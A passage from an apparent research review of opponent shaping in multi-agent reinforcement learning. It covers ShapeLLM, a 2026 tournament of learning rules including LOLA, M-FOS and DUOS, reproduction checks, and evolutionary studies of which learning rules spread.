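| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. The average payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in over 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* notes that the shaper's average is higher than any extortionate strategy could achieve (the limit is about 3.67 with these payoffs). During training, the shaper sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly cut it almost to zero.

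In Chicken, the shaper made the learner swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Pairs of naive learners settled on hare in 90% of runs, whereas pairs with a shaper settled on stag. In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, so it no longer had a reason to defect. The learner still had one, but the shaper taught it to cooperate.

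The result held whether the learner's initial probability of cooperating was about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The extra information in the prompt doesn't explain the result either, because a naive learner that also saw the outcome counts for the current episode still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and gained nothing in matching pennies. In Chicken, such a learner won with one set of action labels and lost with another, because the labels changed how the models played at the start.

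However, the learners learned poorly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner could have secured 1 per round by defecting, and in matching pennies it could have secured 0 by playing randomly. One possible reason is that the learners explored too little. The learner updated on 100 moves at a time, and at a cooperation rate above 99% a typical batch contained at most one defection, so it had little chance to discover that defecting earned a higher reward. In matching pennies, the researchers also cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth, because at the normal rate even pairs of naive learners settled into predictable play.

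The evaluation paired each shaper with the learner it had trained with, so it doesn't show how the shaper would do against a new learner. The experiments used only one small model and never paired two shapers, so they support only the first step of the account of cooperation, that shapers exploit naive learners. Piche and colleagues contrast ShapeLLM with their own work, which aims at mutual benefit.

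### What cooperation needs from the population

According to Meulemans and colleagues, exploitable agents help because they make reciprocity profitable. Against a partner that never cooperates, a reciprocating agent does as well as a defector, since it has no cooperation to return. In theory, even a small share of naive learners in a population of defectors therefore makes reciprocity the better strategy. In Meulemans and colleagues' exact calculation, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium at any share above zero. With sampled data, a small share would give only a faint signal. Meulemans and colleagues used 75% naive learners in their sampled prisoner's dilemma experiment, and Weis and colleagues used 50% fixed strategies.

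The exploitable agents must also respond to incentives, because a shaper cannot extort an agent whose strategy is fixed. The random strategies in Weis and colleagues' experiment therefore help only indirectly, by training the learning agents to adapt.

The exploitation must not be too harsh, either. In the simplified model, an extortioner gives another extortioner a reason to cooperate only if it returns more than half of its partner's cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER ended up cooperating in about a tenth of rounds, and ShapeLLM in even fewer. If two agents kept treating each other this way, neither would gain by cooperating. This might also explain why the harsher A2C extortioners sometimes fell back into defection, though Weis and colleagues did not test that explanation.

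Even moderate exploitation leads to cooperation only in games where a shaper gets what it wants by rewarding the learner, because another shaper can benefit from the same reward. In Chicken, a shaper gets what it wants by refusing to swerve, which doesn't benefit another shaper. Meulemans et al. and Weis et al. tested their account only in dilemmas where both players gain from cooperation.

Once shapers cooperate, they may no longer need naive learners. In the exact experiments, two extortioners came to cooperate without naive learners. But Hutter's naive agents drifted away from tit-for-tat, so this cooperation might not last. In a mixed group, the naive learners would keep rewarding reciprocity, which might prevent this drift.

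Cooperation can emerge without exploiters, as it did among Wolfe and Plotkin's naive learners with varied learning rates. These populations could also recover cooperation after a disturbance, which Wolfe and Plotkin proved is impossible when all agents learn at the same rate.

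## Tournaments and populations of learning rules

Whether shapers learn to cooperate with each other depends on which agents they meet in training, and a learning rule's reward after training also depends on its opponents. Most of the experiments so far tested one pairing at a time, whereas a tournament tests each rule against a whole field. LOLA was the only shaper in a 2018 tournament, but almost all its opponents were shapers in a much larger one in 2026.

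### The 2018 round robin

Foerster and colleagues ran a tournament between LOLA with exact gradients and four older algorithms, in which each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. Two were forms of Q-learning. One learns the value of each of its own actions, and the other learns the value of each combination of both players' actions. The third, policy hill-climbing, gradually shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimated value. The fourth, "Win or Learn Fast", does the same but takes larger steps when it is losing.

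LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies it finished near the middle, and the differences were within the error bars. Foerster and colleagues took the first result as a sign that LOLA had shaped the other algorithms. But they published only each algorithm's overall return, so it is unclear whether LOLA outscored its opponents or got them to cooperate on equal terms. LOLA also had exact returns and derivatives, while the older algorithms had to estimate values from play.

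### The 2026 tournament

Lee and colleagues held one tournament each for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

In the matrix games, each pairing plays 128 lifetimes for each combination of trained agents. A lifetime is 50 matches of 20 rounds each. Learners start each lifetime with a fresh policy and update it between matches. An entrant's score is its average reward per round over the whole lifetime, averaged over all opponents except its own copy. Rewards earned while learning therefore count as much as later ones.

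The entrants in the prisoner's dilemma had very different information about their opponents:

| Entrant | Information about the opponent |
|---|---|
| DUOS (Lee and colleagues' own rule) | Moves in the last match |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG | Moves in every round so far |
| M-FOS | Complete policy from the last match |
| M-FOS-H, a variant of M-FOS | Moves in the last match |
| LOLA, POLA | Moves in the last match, and payoffs |
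| Reciprocator | Complete policy, payoffs, and 2,048 practice matches per update |
| Naive learner | Complete policy from the last match |

(Reciprocator is the method from *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, which shapes through an extra reward tied to the opponent's returns.)

LOLA and POLA fitted a model of the opponent's policy to its moves and assumed that the opponent would take a naive step. LOLA's look-ahead rate equaled the true step size of the tournament's naive learner, so its forecast for that opponent could be wrong only because of errors in the fitted policy and the usual approximations in the formula.

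### DUOS, a learned update rule

DUOS stands for Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping. LOLA uses an update derived by hand, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as the update rule. After each match, the network receives statistics on each of the five situations that a memory-one policy distinguishes, including how often the situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it, and what DUOS earned there. The network then outputs how far to raise or lower the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of cooperating to the probability of defecting.

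Each update must change DUOS's log-odds of cooperating by less than 1. If DUOS cooperates half the time in some situation, one update can raise that to 73% at most. M-FOS, by contrast, can replace its whole policy between matches.

Lee and colleagues trained the rule over lifetimes of 100 matches to maximise DUOS's average return. In the first stage, 40% of the weight went to copies of DUOS, 40% to naive learners, and the rest to opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. During training, random noise altered the rule's suggested changes. A change became more likely if the rest of the lifetime went better than it did in three other lifetimes with the same starting policies. This method doesn't require differentiating through any player's learning. In the tournament, the rule stays fixed but continues to adjust the policy.

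### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

This table gives the row player's average reward per round against six of the nine entrants. The last column is the row player's average over all eight opponents.

| | M-FOS | SHAPER | LOLA | POLA | Naive | DUOS | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | – | 1.42 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 3.88 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| **SHAPER** | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 1.61 | 3.53 | 2.13 | 1.94 |
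| **LOLA** | 1.53 | 1.77 | – | 1.34 | 2.90 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| **POLA** | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.39 | – | 3.75 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| **Naive** | 1.08 | 1.57 | 2.60 | 1.26 | – | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| **DUOS** | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 1.28 | 3.96 | 2.93 | 2.18 |

LOLA earned 2.90 per round against the naive learner, which earned 2.60. Relative to mutual defection, which gives each player 1, LOLA took 54% of the joint gain, a little less than the 60% it took in 2018. LOLA therefore exploits a naive learner only by taking a slightly larger share. M-FOS took 97% of the joint gain. DUOS earned even more than M-FOS and left the naive learner with 0.90, less than it would have secured by always defecting.

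The shapers did much worse against each other. Among LOLA, POLA, M-FOS, M-FOS-H, SHAPER and COALA-PG, the average reward was 1.37, much closer to the reward for mutual defection than to that for mutual cooperation. The last four had trained only against naive learners, and LOLA and POLA model their opponent as one. This result fits the earlier finding that shapers need to meet other shapers in training before they learn to cooperate with them. DUOS had trained against copies of itself, and two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end of a lifetime.

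After training only on naive learners, M-FOS outscored LOLA by just 0.13 per round. In Lu and colleagues' round robin, where M-FOS trained against LOLA, it pushed LOLA's score below the payoff for mutual defection.

LOLA's score of 1.96 put it second. M-FOS and SHAPER earned much more than LOLA from the naive learner, but LOLA made up the difference against other opponents, mainly DUOS, with which it partly cooperated. Without DUOS in the field, the recalculated averages put SHAPER first with 1.92, M-FOS second with 1.90 and LOLA third with 1.85.

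DUOS came first although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. A player that loses a pairing 2.58 to 2.76 still scores more than one that wins 1.66 to 1.53. Lee and colleagues compare this to Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent in their match.

### How DUOS gets a naive learner to cooperate

At the start of a lifetime, DUOS and the naive learner each cooperate in about half of all rounds. In the last match, the learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. These rates and DUOS's reward of 4.39 imply that the learner earns about 0.57 per round by then.

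One possible explanation is that DUOS finds an extortionate policy, against which cooperating is the learner's best reply. Lee and colleagues tested this by replaying each lifetime with the same naive learner and the same initial learner policy, but with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and DUOS's reward fell to 1.37. The learner's own reward rose to an average of 1.15 per round over the lifetime.

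So DUOS's final policy gives the learner little reason to cooperate. The learner cooperates because of the sequence of policies it has faced. M-FOS also used a sequence of policies to push naive learners' payoffs below those of mutual defection.

The naive learner's step size may contribute to its losses, as it did in the earlier example of a shaper that alternated between two policies. The tournament's naive learner took steps more than eight times as large as those in the first stage of DUOS's training, and larger than any used later in that training. M-FOS had trained against naive learners with exactly the tournament's step size in this game, but DUOS still earned slightly more from the naive learner, so DUOS's rule carries over to faster learners than those it trained against. The tournament included only one speed of naive learner, so it doesn't show how much a slower one would lose.

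### Training against exploiters

After the first stage of training, Lee and colleagues tried to make DUOS harder to exploit. They did this in six rounds, each with three steps:

1. They froze the current rule and trained a new exploiter against it. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy and chose its own complete policy for the next match.
2. They tested earlier versions of the rule against all the exploiters so far, and calculated the mixture of exploiters that was hardest on those versions.
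3. They trained the rule further, with 30% of the weight on this mixture and the rest on copies of DUOS, naive learners and a set of simple strategies such as tit-for-tat.

To measure the effect, they trained one new exploiter against the rule as it was before the six rounds and another against the final rule. Exploitability is the amount by which the exploiter outscores a reference strategy that faces the same rule. The reference is random play in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, so in the second game the measure counts only what the exploiter gains beyond reciprocity.

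| Game | Before | After | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.292 to −0.171 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.114 to +0.057 |

Exploitability fell in all ten matching pennies runs, and the tournament results improved too. DUOS lost to M-FOS, M-FOS-H and SHAPER in this game before the extra training, but afterwards it beat all six opponents, some by tiny margins. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell in only three of five runs and the tournament score hardly changed.

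The mixture gives more weight to exploiters that hurt DUOS more, which may partly explain the difference. In matching pennies, these exploiters also gain the most, but in the prisoner's dilemma an exploiter can hurt DUOS without gaining much itself.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the exploiters. The final rule had 2,000 training steps and the earlier one 800, and the extra steps included naive learners of varied speeds and several new strategies. A control with the same extra training but no exploiters would show how much the exploiters contributed. The remaining 0.144 is substantial for a game in which random play loses nothing on average, and a better search might find a larger weakness.

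Lee and colleagues did not train exploiters against LOLA. The closest evidence from the tournament is that LOLA lost 0.16 per round to both M-FOS and DUOS in matching pennies.

### Scores in the other games

These are the tournament scores of five entrants, per round in the matrix games and per step in the Coin Game:

| Entrant | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
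|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3.42 | 0.05 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 3.58 | 0.33 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 3.67 | 0.19 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | −0.08 | 1.49 | 3.55 | did not play |
| Naive | 1.64 | −0.20 | 1.53 | 3.34 | −0.29 |

In Chicken, the naive learner finished ahead of LOLA, M-FOS and SHAPER. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS and SHAPER nearly always went straight. The naive learner gave way to them and earned 0.98 against each. LOLA did not give way and earned 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.06 against SHAPER.

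Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to this game after calculating the first scores, which shows how much a single entrant can change the ranking. Without SHAPER, DUOS was first, LOLA second and the naive learner fourth. With SHAPER, Reciprocator was first, the naive learner second, DUOS third and LOLA fourth. The other learning rules had not changed, but giving way had become more valuable because there was another opponent that never swerves.

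DUOS played Chicken and the Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. A version trained in Chicken scored 2.11 in the field without SHAPER, up from 1.81, but fell from first place to third. It gave way to opponents that went straight, which helped M-FOS even more, raising its score from 1.60 to 2.31. The Chicken-trained version had an exploitability of 0.885, compared with 0.020 for the rule from the prisoner's dilemma, even though both had trained against exploiters. DUOS learns to maximise its own return, and the best reply to an opponent that never swerves is to swerve, so training against exploiters can teach it to give way to them.

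In the Stag Hunt, DUOS earned more than every opponent it faced but came fifth of seven. A player can outscore its partner in this game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and both then miss the higher payoff of 4 each for hunting stag together. M-FOS and SHAPER coordinated on stag almost perfectly, averaging 3.97 each. Shapers that fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore do very well together when neither would gain by deviating.

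The Coin Game is the only one of the five games whose policies are too large for a table of probabilities. DUOS uses a simpler rule there, which can only scale an ordinary policy-gradient update up or down, separately for each combination of the coins that the two players last collected. In training, all these multipliers ended up between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS was in effect a naive learner. LOLA and POLA played only the matrix games. Of the five learners that played the Coin Game, DUOS came third, behind SHAPER and M-FOS. This result is no evidence that a learned update rule can shape opponents in larger games.

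### Reproduction checks

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tested whether their implementations reproduced published results, setting pass marks in advance where possible. LOLA and POLA passed easily. Pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients earned −1.04 in the original prisoner's dilemma, close to the published −1.06, and the POLA implementation matched the original code to within a billionth.

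Several newer methods did not pass:

- **Advantage Alignment:** there was no released code for the prisoner's dilemma, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method from LOQA's code. None of six runs learned the published policy, three with the usual payoffs and three with every payoff raised by 1.5.
- **LOQA:** one of three runs succeeded with the settings in the paper, and none of three with the settings in the released code.
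- **COALA-PG:** again there was no released code. The reconstruction learned to shape naive learners faster than the original had, but it did not recover the cooperation between shapers in a mixed group.
- **SHAPER:** it averaged 2.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, short of the required 3.15.

Lee and colleagues left out Advantage Alignment and LOQA, and included SHAPER with a warning. They entered COALA-PG only in the prisoner's dilemma, and only the version trained against naive learners. That version came last, with 1.54, but this is weak evidence of how the mixed-group agents in the original experiments would perform.

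Six or fewer runs of a rebuilt method can't establish that the original results were wrong, since a missing detail could explain the difference. The failure to reproduce COALA-PG's results still matters for the theory that extortion leads to cooperation, because the mixed-group experiment is one of the theory's main supports. The experiments by Weis and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues did not try to reproduce, support the same theory with a different method.

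Some checks raised doubts about the tests themselves. Reciprocator failed all eight runs with the formula in its paper and passed all eight with its released code, so the code and the paper evidently describe different methods. Its Coin Game check was uninformative, because two ordinary naive learners also met the pass mark in one of two control runs. M-FOS did considerably better in the Coin Game than its paper reported.

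### Which learning rules would spread

Tournament scores do not measure what happens as successful rules become more common. Evolutionary game theory often models this with the replicator equation, in which a rule's share of the population grows if its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below.

The payoffs in the 2018 paper make this simple for the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA earned more than a naive learner against both naive learners and LOLA agents, so in a population of these two rules, LOLA would take over completely. In Chicken, LOLA gains against naive learners but crashes into other LOLA agents. If x is LOLA's share of the population, Lu and colleagues' payoffs give both rules the same average when

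−0.97x = 0.94(1 − x) − 85.96x

The solution is x ≈ 0.011, so LOLA would spread when rare but stop spreading once it reached about 1% of the population. Everyone would then earn about −0.01 per round, slightly less than in a population of only naive learners.

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated this kind of competition between a selfish learner and fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), a rule that never predicts its opponent's learning. The selfish learner, which closely resembles the naive learner, tries a small random change to its memory-one strategy and keeps the change if its own payoff rises. FMTL tries the same kind of change. If the two players' payoffs are far apart, it usually keeps changes that narrow the gap. If the payoffs are close, it usually keeps changes that raise their sum.

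With payoffs equivalent to those in the LOLA experiments, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. When one of the two players used FMTL, most pairs cooperated. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so an FMTL player begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the sum of the payoffs. Because it also aims for equal payoffs, its cooperation stays conditional, and once its strategy rewards cooperation enough, the selfish learner begins to cooperate too. FMTL thus changes its opponent's incentives much as LOLA does. It has no model of the opponent's learning, but it needs to know both players' payoffs.

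Which rule spreads depends on how long the players learn before selection acts on their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning wins, because the FMTL player loses payoff by cooperating before its partner has learned to reciprocate. With slightly more steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over. After about 60 steps, FMTL takes over even when it starts rare. In some games where taking turns gives the highest total payoff, selfish learning can survive even after many learning steps, because selfish pairs already reach that total, though they may share it unfairly.

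FMTL needs both of its objectives, the sum of payoffs and their equality. Players that maximized only the sum cooperated unconditionally and selfish learners exploited them, while players that pursued only equality reached equal but low payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues did not simulate LOLA, so it is unknown whether FMTL or LOLA would win.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a fixed computer strategy. Some faced an extortionate strategy and others a generous one, and in both cases a person earned the most by always cooperating. By the last three rounds, people cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous strategy but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer. Extortion works on an opponent that cares only about its own payoff, and people who think they are playing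 another person often care about fairness too.

### LOLA in a large population

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 agents that met in random pairs and learned after every encounter. Each agent was either a naive learner or a LOLA agent and could not change its rule, so the simulations show how LOLA affects a population's behavior but not whether LOLA would spread.

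In this Stag Hunt, hunting hare always pays 1, and hunting stag pays s if both players do it and 0 otherwise. Populations of naive learners ended up hunting hare, while populations of LOLA agents ended up hunting stag, because LOLA adds a shaping term to the naive gradient. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, the naive gradient towards stag is sq − 1, which is positive only if q is above 1/s. With s = 1.8 this threshold is 0.56, and the agents started at around one half, so the naive gradient initially pointed towards hare. The shaping term is ηs²p, where p is the agent's own probability of hunting stag and η is the look-ahead rate. It always points towards stag, because an agent that hunts stag more often gives its partner a reason to do the same.

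In mixed populations with s = 1.8, LOLA agents led everyone to play stag only if they made up more than 86% of the population. The required share falls as s rises and reaches zero at s = 2, where the naive threshold is one half.

An agent in this simulation will probably never meet the same partner again, so the benefit of shaping goes to whoever meets that partner next, whereas LOLA's formula assumes that the agent itself will benefit. If agents could switch to whichever rule earned more, naive learners might do better by letting LOLA agents take the losses from moving the population towards stag. Bouteiller and colleagues did not test this.

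Random matching also removed LOLA's aggression in Hawk-Dove, a game much like Chicken. A LOLA agent that trained against itself played hawk 70% of the time, more often than at the equilibrium, which lowered both players' payoffs. In the large population, the average behaviour settled at the equilibrium, though more slowly than with naive learners. In populations that mixed the two rules, LOLA agents were no more likely than naive learners to become hawks. In rock-paper-scissors, naive learners split into three groups, each of which nearly always played a single move, while LOLA agents all learned to choose at random.

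### When noisy learning pays

A player can also steer a learner without predicting it, simply by learning less precisely. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied players who occasionally consider switching their action in a one-shot game. The probability of switching is

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much the switch would raise the player's payoff. The parameter β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the player switches at random half the time, and at a very high β it switches only if that pays.

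In the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Chicken, the less sensitive player can do better. In one example, a player who gives way while the other doesn't gets 0.1, and both get 0 if neither gives way. Whenever a player with β = 2 who is giving way considers switching, it stops giving way with probability 0.45, even though this lowers its payoff by 0.1. For a player with β = 16, the probability is only 0.17. When the less sensitive player stops giving way, its more sensitive partner soon gives way instead. The less sensitive player then gets 1.5 and would lose 0.5 by switching back, so it is less likely to switch than before.

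The noisy player has the same kind of advantage as a LOLA driver who refuses to swerve, but it doesn't forecast. When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve, sensitivity stopped rising at about 5.6 in one such game. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, it rose without limit, and average payoffs fell as players became better at finding the defecting action. In one Stag Hunt, the population split into very noisy learners and very precise ones.

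Biologists have found similar effects in models of animals that learn while competing. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) showed that an individual can exploit other learners by influencing them to take the less rewarding of two roles. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) modelled competition for resources and found that biases in how individuals value their actions readily evolve. In many cases selection then favoured different biases in different individuals, so the population did not settle on a single learning rule.

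### Larger groups

Most of these studies use two-player games, where one player's behaviour strongly affects what the other learns. In a larger group, each player has less influence on the rest, and it is harder to reward or punish one member without affecting the others.

Couto and colleagues still found all three patterns in groups of three: sensitivity that rose without limit, sensitivity that levelled off, and populations that split. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended shaping methods to games with three to five players, some with several shapers at once. The shapers reached outcomes with higher total welfare than naive learners, but their relative performance fell when they had many co-players.
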